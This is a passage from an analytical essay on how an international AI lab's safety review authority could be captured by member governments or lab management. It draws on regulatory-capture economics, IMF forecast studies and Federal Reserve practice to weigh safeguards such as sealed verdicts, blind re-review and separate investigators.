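A captured head can also easily hide a lack of dissent. In the example with a 15% normal rate, a single dissent among the 20 approvals would cut the estimated chance of capture from 81% to about 33%. The head could arrange this by asking a colleague to object to something harmless once a year. The auditor should therefore read what the dissents are about instead of just counting them.

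### Unanimous witnesses

Too much agreement can also weaken confidence in a single decision. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are so biased that a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

Starting from even odds, three witnesses who all pick the suspect make guilt about 94% likely. With more unanimous witnesses that figure falls, reaching about 59% after ten. Ordinary witnesses make so many mistakes that ten in agreement probably saw a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues find a similar intuition in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that heard most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

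The probability falls back toward 50%, where it started, and not toward innocence. Similarly, evidence that a panel was captured would make its approval worthless without showing that the model was dangerous, so the council would need a new review.

The argument applies less well to reviewers who have read the same test report and discussed it for a week, because they may agree for good reasons. Gunn and colleagues make the same point about judges who talk to one another. Ten matching opinions should surprise an auditor more if the reviewers formed them separately.

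### What else to look for

Other signs don't depend on anyone being willing to dissent. Each may have an innocent explanation, but the details can suggest whether a government or the lab's management was responsible.

| Sign | Points to a member state if | Points to management if | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings soften between draft and final version | Only one country's models benefit | Late or expensive models benefit, whoever sponsors them | New test results arrived |
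| Approvals bunch before a date | The date is a summit or an election | The date is an internal milestone | Applications also arrive in bunches |
| Powerful members get gentler treatment | It follows political alliances | It follows the lab's need for money | Their contractors do better work |
| A threshold or grading rule changes after results arrive | A delegate proposed the change | The director or the testers proposed it | The old rule was faulty |
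| Data are missing or late | A national contractor or the host government held them | The lab's own evaluators held them | Equipment failed |

Researchers and judges have already used some of these signs. The FDA studies looked at approvals just before deadlines, and the salmon panel looked at how Australia's draft report had changed.

The middle columns are only a rough guide. At the World Bank, the changes to China's data benefited one country, which would suggest capture by a member state, but managers made the changes. An auditor who found the same pattern in a lab would have to look at who requested the change as well as who gained.

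*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that weak evidence for a claim can make the claim less believable when stronger evidence would have been easy to get. If the claim were true, someone would probably have run the stronger test and reported a success. Suppose management sends the authority ten quick tests in which a model seems harmless, but leaves out a two-day test that would settle the matter. The authority might reasonably be more worried after reading the file than before. Still, nobody may have thought of the longer test, so the authority should ask for it before accusing anyone.

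### Favouritism in the IMF's forecasts

The IMF publishes economic forecasts for nearly all its member countries. Anyone can later compare these forecasts with what happened and look for gentler treatment of countries friendly with powerful members. To make the forecasts, staff start with an economic model, then adjust it using their judgement.

Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, compared the IMF's autumn forecasts for the following year with the actual results for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They measured each country's closeness to the United States, which had the largest share of IMF votes (about 17%), by how often the two voted the same way in the United Nations General Assembly.

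As elections approached, the IMF gave lower inflation forecasts, relative to actual inflation, to countries that usually voted with the United States and higher ones to countries that usually voted against it. Kenya, for example, seldom voted with the United States and held an election in 2002. In the statistical model, these two facts account for 2.7 percentage points of excess in Kenya's forecast. The IMF's forecast was 3 points too high, in a year when inflation was only 2%.

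But the same model predicted an error of 0.4 points for Argentina in 2003, and the IMF was wrong by 34.6. A pattern across hundreds of forecasts is very weak evidence about any one of them. The results for economic growth were also weaker. Countries friendly with the United States generally received more optimistic growth forecasts, but in one version of the analysis the effect reversed when Dreher and colleagues left out the riskiest borrowers. A temporary seat on the UN Security Council, which other research has linked to easier IMF loans, made no clear difference to forecasts of either kind.

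Dreher and colleagues also tested whether the IMF skewed its forecasts to protect itself. In one of their two main analyses, countries that owed a larger share of the IMF's outstanding loans received lower inflation forecasts. They call this "defensive forecasting" and reason that bad news about a large borrower would make the IMF look like a careless lender. This resembles capture by management, while favouritism toward American allies resembles capture by member states. They accept that their data can't show whether anyone deliberately altered a particular forecast.

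*Room for discretion?* (Lang and Presbitero, 2018) had a better point of comparison, because it could compare staff decisions with the output of fixed rules. The IMF and the World Bank use these rules to rate poor countries' risk of being unable to pay their debts, and staff can override the rating. The paper used internal data from 2006 to 2015 to find the overrides. Staff were more likely to improve the ratings of countries aligned with the two institutions' major shareholders, especially in election years and when the rules gave no clear-cut answer.

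This would be a good method for an AI lab to copy, provided the lab records what its written standard implies before anyone applies judgement. Auditors should pay most attention to models close to a threshold, where a small favour can change the result and is easy to defend.

The most recent study, *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2025), extends this work to 1,013 debt reports on 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. It found that countries close to the United States got better ratings and more positive summaries, while countries that received more Chinese aid got worse ratings. It found no consistent bias in the growth forecasts.

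Countries that borrow from China may instead deserve their worse ratings because they conceal more of their debts. To test this, Cheng and colleagues examined a 2010 reform that raised China's share of IMF votes by 2.3 percentage points. If hidden debts were the whole explanation, the reform shouldn't have mattered. In several of their comparisons, forecasts for countries close to China became less pessimistic after the reform. This suggests that voting power matters, but the evidence is far from conclusive because many of the estimates are imprecise, the test covers forecasts and not ratings, and the dataset was still incomplete.

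The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Forecasts* (2014) found no substantial bias outside recessions and crises, and about the same accuracy as private forecasters. The evidence of favouritism could also be right, because favourable forecasts for some countries and harsh ones for others can cancel out in the average.

The evaluators examined 103 loan programmes from 2002 to 2011 and did find that growth forecasts were too optimistic in those that exceeded the IMF's normal lending limits. These were fewer than 15% of the programmes but accounted for more than 80% of the money. The IMF had typically reduced or reversed the bias at the first review, normally about three months later.

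Forecasts that stay optimistic only until a large loan is approved look suspicious. However, these forecasts assumed that the borrower would carry out agreed reforms, and staff may simply have learned from the first few months. If an AI lab's risk estimates were regularly lowest on the day of approval and higher three months later, the council should ask whether management had understated the risk to get approval or had learned more since.

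These studies can show that decisions tend to favour someone, but the three tests of capture require more than that. Daniel Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may only mean that the industry's interests coincide with the public's. An AI lab would also often have no later result to compare with its approvals, because an unsafe model may do no visible harm for a long time, whereas inflation figures arrive every year.

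### Sealed judgments

The lab could make captured assent easier to detect by asking each reviewer for a separate written judgement before the panel meets. Reviewers would file a verdict, an estimate of the risk and their main reason where neither the director nor the head of the authority could change them. Over time, these records would also give the council the normal rate of disagreement, which it needs for the Bayes calculation.

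The Federal Reserve has something similar, because each official files an individual interest-rate forecast. In December 2025 only a few members formally opposed a rate cut. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reports that a much larger group of regional bank presidents, who had no vote that year, signalled that they also opposed it. Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (2025) traces this silent dissent to their forecasts for the end of 2025.

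Suppose three of five reviewers privately fail a model, and the panel then clears it unanimously. This doesn't prove that the three were pressured, since discussion is meant to change minds. But the minutes should identify the argument or evidence that persuaded them. If the minutes don't, the auditor can ask the three reviewers why they changed their assessments.

Reviewers could defeat the sealed verdicts by agreeing on them before filing. A head who wanted a particular answer could also choose reviewers likely to give it. Sealing offers no protection against filtered information either, because five honest reviewers who read the same misleading summary will probably all approve. The method is better at exposing pressure during the meeting. It might also expose a government that instructs its own nationals, if one reviewer's sealed verdicts always favour the same country.

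### Blind re-review

A second team could repeat some of the authority's reviews without knowing who built the model, which country sponsored it or what the first team decided. If the second team were consistently stricter with one country's models than the first team had been, the first team would need to explain the difference.

A lab with five large models a year would have too few verdicts to compare, but each verdict depends on many smaller judgements. In the invented case of country A's cyberattack model, the result depended on whether successes obtained with hints should count. A second team could regrade several hundred such attempts from different models. If it found that the first team had been too lenient on 12 out of 100 attempts by A's model and 3 out of 100 by the other models, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

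Blinding would be difficult, because an expert may recognise a model from its size or writing style. The second team would also miss whatever management had left out of the file, unless the team could run its own tests. Someone outside the authority should choose the sample at random after the decisions, since reviewers who knew which cases would be checked could take special care with those. Even then, the re-review might come too late to prevent a release, so its main value would be to deter future favours.

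### Drafts and delayed publication

Keeping every draft, with its date and author, would let an auditor see when a finding softened and who had commented on it just before. This record would be most useful against management, which has the most opportunities to comment on drafts. The easiest way around it is to apply pressure by telephone before anyone writes a first draft. Reviewers may also write blander drafts if they expect to be questioned about every change, and the authority would then lose the benefit of circulating rough ideas. Auditors should therefore ask for reasons only when a change affects the verdict.

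Publishing the panel's discussions would let outsiders check them too, but it might discourage honest disagreement. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that releasing transcripts of the Fed's interest-rate meetings would make members less willing to speak candidly and try out new ideas. The Fed settled on releasing them after five years.

Researchers disagree about how publication affects deliberation. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found evidence that the decision to publish had changed members' incentives to dissent, which supports Greenspan's concern. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) argues that publication did not harm the meetings. In either case, members who dislike publicity can have the real argument in private beforehand and read prepared statements at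 the meeting.

For an AI lab, a five-year delay would be long enough for most reviewers to have moved on, but the council would need to know much sooner if someone had captured the authority. An auditor with security clearance could read the full record within weeks, while the public version was withheld. The delay should also depend on the reviewers' careers, because a reviewer who expects to go home to a government job in year six may still be careful about what goes into the transcript.

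## Does protection from one side expose the authority to the other?

A rule that protects the safety authority from governments may leave it more exposed to the lab's management. For instance, a council that can't dismiss the authority's head at will also can't quickly dismiss one who has grown too close to the director. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, using models in which supervisors may make secret deals with the people they supervise.

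### The price of an honest report

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model whose three layers match Agrell and Gautier's government, regulator and firm. In it, a principal hires a supervisor to find out what an agent is hiding, such as the real cost of the agent's work.

The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the agent is hiding and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The two can therefore make a side deal in which the supervisor keeps quiet and the agent shares the gain. The principal can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best offer.

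Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, applies this to a government, a regulator and a company. In simplified notation, the condition for preventing a deal is

s ≥ k × S

where s is the value of honest reporting to the supervisor and S is the agent's stake, meaning what the agent would lose if the truth came out. The factor k runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can reward the supervisor. If every favour costs the agent five times what it is worth to the supervisor, k is 0.2. An agent who can hand over cash with no risk of discovery has a k of 1.

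In an AI lab, management could be the agent and the authority's reviewers the supervisor. If clearing an unsafe model is worth 100 to management and k is 0.2, management's best offer is worth 20 to the reviewers. s includes everything the reviewers would lose by hiding a result, such as their good name and, if someone found out, their jobs. The lab could also raise s by paying a bonus for every dangerous result, but this would be unwise. Reviewers can't forge proof in Tirole's sense, but they have to interpret ambiguous tests, and a bonus would tempt them to exaggerate.

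The lab can also reduce S. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) argues that organisations should respond to the threat of capture by reducing interest groups' stakes in regulation. An AI lab could do this by having the authority rule on training runs early, or by not linking the director's pay to release dates. Cutting management's stake from 100 to 50 would halve its best offer, whoever the authority reported to.

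A supervisor can be rewarded after leaving office. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a company may prefer to offer regulators a well-paid future job rather than a secret bribe. Everyone can see who gets the jobs, so regulators still in office learn that the company rewards leniency. Similarly, if a member state's ministry found a good post for every reviewer who did what it wanted, the state's other nationals at the authority would learn that it rewards compliance.

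De Chiara and Schwarz find that banning regulators from later working for the firms they regulated is usually less efficient than allowing it only after certain reports. A lab might let reviewers work for a contractor they had reviewed only if they had stopped its model. This would deter fewer good experts from joining the authority than a full ban would, but a reviewer who wanted a job with the contractor would have a reason to stop its model.

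A reviewer can also agree not to look for problems. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to include an agent who rewards the supervisor for not monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to reveal something. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are often expensive and inconclusive, so the council probably couldn't ignore it. The council could require the authority to list the tests it considered but did not run.

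### What independence costs

In *Regulatory Inertia*, Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) find that making a regulator independent of politicians gives the regulator and the interest group more opportunities to collude, which makes capture harder to deter. But independence also makes policy steadier when successive governments want different things, because each finds it harder to move policy all the way to its own ideal. The current majority can also use the regulator's independence to influence what a later government does.

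*Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) explains why independence gives a regulator and a company more room to collude. A regulator from the governing party's team leaves when another party takes power, so a company can make a deal with this regulator only after an election. An independent regulator stays whoever wins, so the company can make a deal before the election that covers every result.

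The earlier deal is more effective because large favours are harder to hide than small ones. Suppose a favour that costs the company x is worth x − x²/200 to the regulator. A favour of 80 is then worth 48, and a favour of 40 is worth 32. Two parties have equal chances of winning the election. If the company pays 80 after one result and nothing after the other, the regulator gains 24 on average. If it pays 40 whoever wins, the regulator gains 32. Both deals cost the company 40 on average, but the earlier deal buys a third more influence.

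If large and small favours were equally easy to hide, spreading them out would bring no advantage. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort find that, even with this extra risk of capture, independence makes society better off on average when judged before anyone knows who will win.

A European merger case resembles the situation of a joint lab. In September 1991, the European Commission's merger officials recommended rejecting a merger between ATR, a Franco-Italian aircraft maker, and De Havilland. The French and Italian governments strongly criticised the recommendation but had little control over the officials. Leon Brittan, the responsible commissioner, said nobody wanted a system that served only "the countries that shout loudest".

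Other critics have found EU merger control opaque and lax, which Faure-Grimaud and Martimort read as a sign of possible capture by companies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the EU resisted governments. Two governments demonstrably failed to get their way, but an agency can be lax for many reasons, including too few staff.

### How well do these models fit an AI lab?

The member states take the place of the politicians, and management takes the place of the regulated company. If no government can easily remove the head of the authority, the head has years to develop an understanding with the director, and the council has less power to intervene. The same protection should keep the authority's decisions from swinging each time a member changes government or a new coalition controls the council.

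The models fit the lab poorly in several ways. Governments in the models take turns in power, while member states sit on the council together. A state that loses a vote can still ask questions afterwards, often more effectively than an opposition party can. But the council's majority can change without an election, whenever one state trades its vote.

The models also include only one party that would gain from a secret deal, whereas at the lab a member state that sponsored a project would gain too. In the models that party is an outside company, but the lab's director is hired by the council, which can also dismiss them. This gives governments power over management, but it also lets them use management to influence the authority, as happened with the World Bank's *Doing Business* report.

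Tirole's model assumes that reviewers can hide results but not exaggerate them, which matters here too. The model works well for a government that wants to shield its own AI model and needs reviewers to hide a bad result. A government that wants to obstruct a rival might need them to hide a reassuring result, which the model also covers, but it might instead need them to exaggerate a worrying one, which the model leaves out. The formula also doesn't cover reviewers who have sincerely come to share the director's outlook, since nobody needs to offer them anything.

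### When both sides can make an offer

The formula can still show how protection against one side may fail against the other. Suppose management has a stake of 100 in a decision and one member state has a stake of 60. The lab is choosing between three arrangements, with invented values of k:

- **Close council control.** Delegates appoint the head, set the reviewers' pay and read their files. Management finds it hard to offer favours unnoticed (k = 0.2), but a state can easily offer a promotion or threaten a job (k = 0.6).
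- **Insulation from states.** Governments have almost no say over the authority's staff (k = 0.1), but nobody above the authority watches its dealings with the director (k = 0.5).
- **Divided oversight.** The council appoints the head, an expert board judges the reviewers' work, and an outside auditor inspects the files. Both sides have some room to offer favours (k = 0.3 for each).

| Arrangement | Management's best offer | The state's best offer | What honest reporting must be worth |
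|---|---|---|---|
| Close council control | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.6 × 60 = 36 | 36 |
| Insulation from states | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 50 |
| Divided oversight | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 30 |

Honest reporting has to be worth at least as much to reviewers as the larger offer in each row, because a reviewer who resists only the smaller offer can still be captured by the other side. If honesty is worth 40 to the reviewers, council control and divided oversight both prevent capture. Insulation does not, because management's offer exceeds 40, even though the state's best offer has fallen from 36 to 6. A lab that tracked only government interference would miss this failure and judge the reform a great success.

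A larger stake for the state can reverse this ranking. If the state's leading AI company depended on the decision and its stake rose from 60 to 200, its best offers would be 120 under council control, 20 under insulation and 60 under divided oversight. Insulation would then be the safest arrangement, with a threshold of 50. With these values of k, council control is safer than insulation only while the state's stake is below about 83, and divided oversight is safer only while it is below about 167. A lab whose members have competing national AI companies might therefore need more insulation than one whose members mostly want to share the results.

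The table also assumes that the two sides act separately. If management and the state both want the same model cleared, the reviewers could accept offers from both. The combined offer would be 56 under council control, 56 under insulation and 48 under divided oversight. Moving from council control to insulation would then change who had the influence without reducing the combined offer.

Insulation from states doesn't have to raise management's k to 0.5. It does so in this example because the council gives up inspection as well as control. The council could give up the power to instruct or punish reviewers and still have someone check their dealings with the director. Delegates would be a poor choice because they would learn from draft findings which rival's model is in trouble. An auditor could instead wait until the authority had made its decisions, then report to the whole council on how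 they were made.

Management's k shouldn't fall to zero either. In Tai's model of capture, an interest group produces less useful information if the regulator is impossible to persuade. The lab would have to stop the director from offering favours while still allowing honest argument.

The council can't learn the value of either k from a founding treaty. *The independence of regulatory authorities* compares regulators' independence in law with their independence in practice, using data from European countries. Some regulators are independent in practice but not in law. A lab could learn more from where former reviewers go to work, or from how often the director calls the head before a decision.

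### Two regulators are harder to buy

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators can help prevent capture, even if none of them is especially honest. A regulator with only part of the information has less to offer anyone trying to capture it.

Laffont's later paper gives a simple version in which two regulators monitor the same company with different methods. The same reasoning applies to two teams reviewing the same AI model. Suppose the model is unsafe, and each team has a 60% chance of finding proof, whatever the other finds. As in the last row of the table, management's best offer is worth 30. If one team ran both sets of tests, honest reporting would have to be worth 30 to that team.

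With two teams, hiding the proof helps management only if the other team has missed it. Each team has to decide whether to accept a deal without knowing what the other has found. If each expects the other to be honest, an offer of 30 is worth only 12 on average, because there is a 40% chance that the other team has found nothing. Honest reporting then needs to be worth only 12 to match the offer.

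The threshold would be lower still if the two teams tended to find the same things. If they always did, neither could keep a finding secret, so management would have nothing to gain from a deal. But the second team would then add nothing to what the lab knew about the model. Giving the teams different tests would reveal more dangers but make them easier to hide. As a compromise, each team could run its own tests and repeat a few of the other's.

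This protection can fail if each team expects the other to stay silent, because the full offer of 30 is then tempting again and both may hide the proof. Laffont points out that the principal can prevent this by reserving the reward for a regulator who reports something the other did not. In a lab, this would mean giving special credit to a team that caught what the other had missed.

The larger problem is that the regulators may cooperate. Laffont and Martimort's result applies to competing regulators who ask for a bribe that the company would accept whatever it was hiding. Laffont says the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that separate regulators won't collude. If the regulators can coordinate their demands, the gain from separating them disappears. He also warns against having two bodies supervise each other, because they can easily exchange favours.

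Two teams at a joint lab might well talk informally, which would give them a chance to coordinate their reports. Sealing their first reports, like the individual reviewers' verdicts, would make coordination harder, but it would also keep the teams from combining two weak clues into a strong one until both had filed.

Separation also needs more experts. Laffont advises developing countries to start with fairly centralised regulation of highly technical industries, because skilled regulators are scarce, and to divide it later. People who can test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities are scarce too, and two weak teams might find less than one good one. Some economists have also argued that specialised regulators are easier to capture, since they deal with the same few companies all the time.

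### Checking again afterwards

A lab could instead divide the work by time, with one body clearing models and another investigating past decisions. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a company that may neglect safety. An inspector may visit before any accident, and an investigation may follow if one happens.

In the model, an investigation after an accident would waste money if everyone were honest, because the company has nothing left to lose by then. It becomes useful once the first inspector can take bribes, because the investigator may uncover the deal. If the same body does both jobs, it can ignore its own earlier corruption.

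The same invented formula for favours shows the effect. A favour that costs management 40 is worth 32 to a reviewer. Suppose a separate investigator has a 50% chance of exposing the deal, in which case the reviewer gets nothing. Management can promise a favour of 80 if the investigator finds nothing, which still costs it 40 on average. But large favours are harder to deliver, and this time that works against management and the reviewer. A favour of 80 is worth only 48, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of collecting it, so the offer is now worth 24 instead of 32.

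Hiriart and colleagues give two examples of governments reorganising safety oversight. Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and investigate accidents. Concern about its independence grew until the government created a separate safety board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy instead merged the office that wrote its safety guidance with the one that oversaw safety performance, which Hiriart and colleagues doubt was wise. They don't compare safety or corruption before and after either change, so the examples don't test their theory.

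The result depends on bribes becoming disproportionately harder to deliver as they get larger. It also assumes that the first inspector and the company expect the later investigator to be honest. If the company could bribe both, the government would have to make honesty worth more to the investigator as well. The extra investigations also cost money.

An AI lab would need a different trigger for the investigation. The theory relies on an accident, but a wrongly cleared AI model may not cause one for years. The lab could instead investigate a random sample of approvals, as in a blind re-review, but let the investigators see messages and meeting records as well as test results. The investigators shouldn't come from the authority or expect to work there next.

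### Delay and blurred responsibility

Dividing power also changes how often honest people make mistakes. Laffont compares requiring two decision-makers to approve a project with letting either approve it alone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Unsafe models cleared | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
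| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either reviewer can approve | 19% | 1% |

Requiring both approvals makes sense when bad projects are common or very harmful, which is the usual argument for caution with advanced AI. But it would almost double the number of false stops, and a government trying to obstruct a rival would need to influence only one reviewer. If both reviewers use the same faulty test, they will make the same mistakes, and the second approval will prevent far fewer false clearances than the table suggests.

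Having two bodies also slows decisions. If each needs three weeks and the second waits for the first, a decision takes six. They could work at the same time, but they would still need a third body or a vote to settle a disagreement. Each extra week strengthens management's case for abolishing one of them.

When there are several overseers, each may also assume that another is watching. Voorn, Genugten and Thiel (2019) reviewed research on public services that several owners provide together, and observed both free-riding and duplicated monitoring. Both can easily happen at once, with some owners doing nothing while others ask for the same reports. *Dealing with multiple principals in at arm's length organizations* describes similar problems, along with lobbying of the companies, in six Dutch companies that municipalities own jointly. Like the AI lab's member states, the owners of these companies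 are governments that share the costs and want different things, though the companies are much less secret and less dangerous than an AI lab.

*Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, analyses why there is too little oversight when several legislators fund a public project and any of them can investigate its real cost. Suppose that any of seven council members could order an audit costing 3, and that its findings would be worth 1 to each member. Together they would gain 7, but no member has a reason to pay for the audit alone.

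The thesis finds that this failure becomes more likely when oversight matters more to the legislators and when their methods of investigation improve. In some cases, better methods even leave them worse off as a group, plausibly because legislators are more tempted to wait for someone else to order an audit when one good audit would serve everyone. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore not guarantee more scrutiny of the safety authority. The lab could avoid this problem by giving one auditor a fixed budget and the duty to investigate, so that no member had to volunteer.

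Shared power also makes it harder to assign blame. If an expert board, an outside regulator and the authority all had to approve a model that later caused harm, each could say it had relied on the other two. The lab could reduce this problem by giving each body a different question. For example, the authority might decide whether the model met the standard, while the outside regulator decided whether the data centre was secure.

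### What each safeguard does to both routes

Most safeguards protect mainly against one side, either member states or lab management, and a few make it easier for the other side to capture the authority. The effects below are tendencies and apply when the lab adopts a safeguard without the others.

| Safeguard | Effect on the member-state route | Effect on the management route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
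| Budgets: several years of funding in advance | Harder to threaten the authority's money | Little effect, unless the director controls the spending | Members can't quickly cut a wasteful authority |
| Appointments: one fixed term, with removal only for cause | Harder to threaten the head | Harder for the director to get the head dismissed, but more time to win the head over | A poor head stays longer |
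| Access rights: first results go straight to the authority | Harder to influence results through the director, but officials on loan see more secrets | Much harder to hide or soften results | More risk of leaks |
| Recusal of interested members | Harder to vote for a national project | Little effect | Awkward when one member has most of the votes |
| Supermajority to overturn a stop | Harder to shield a project, but easier to keep a false stop in force | Harder for the director to win an appeal | False stops last longer |
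| Written risk assessment and comparison with similar cases | Harder to disguise obstruction | Useful mainly if someone can challenge approvals | Time and paperwork |
| Separate pay and promotion for reviewers | Little effect on officials who return to a ministry | Harder to punish or reward reviewers | Less cooperation with engineers |
| Outside regulator with power to refuse | Harder for most states, but easier for the host | Harder to overrule an objection | Delay and dependence on the host |
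| Dissent channel that suspends a release | Harder to silence a reviewer, but a state can misuse it through its nationals | Harder to silence a reviewer | Days or weeks of delay |
| Sealed verdicts and blind re-review | Can expose reviewers who favour their own country | Can expose pressure during a review | Extra expert staff |
| Separate investigators for past approvals | Favours become riskier | Favours become riskier | Often too late to reverse a release |
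| Public override by the council | Less need to pressure reviewers | The director has to persuade the council openly | Overrides may become routine |
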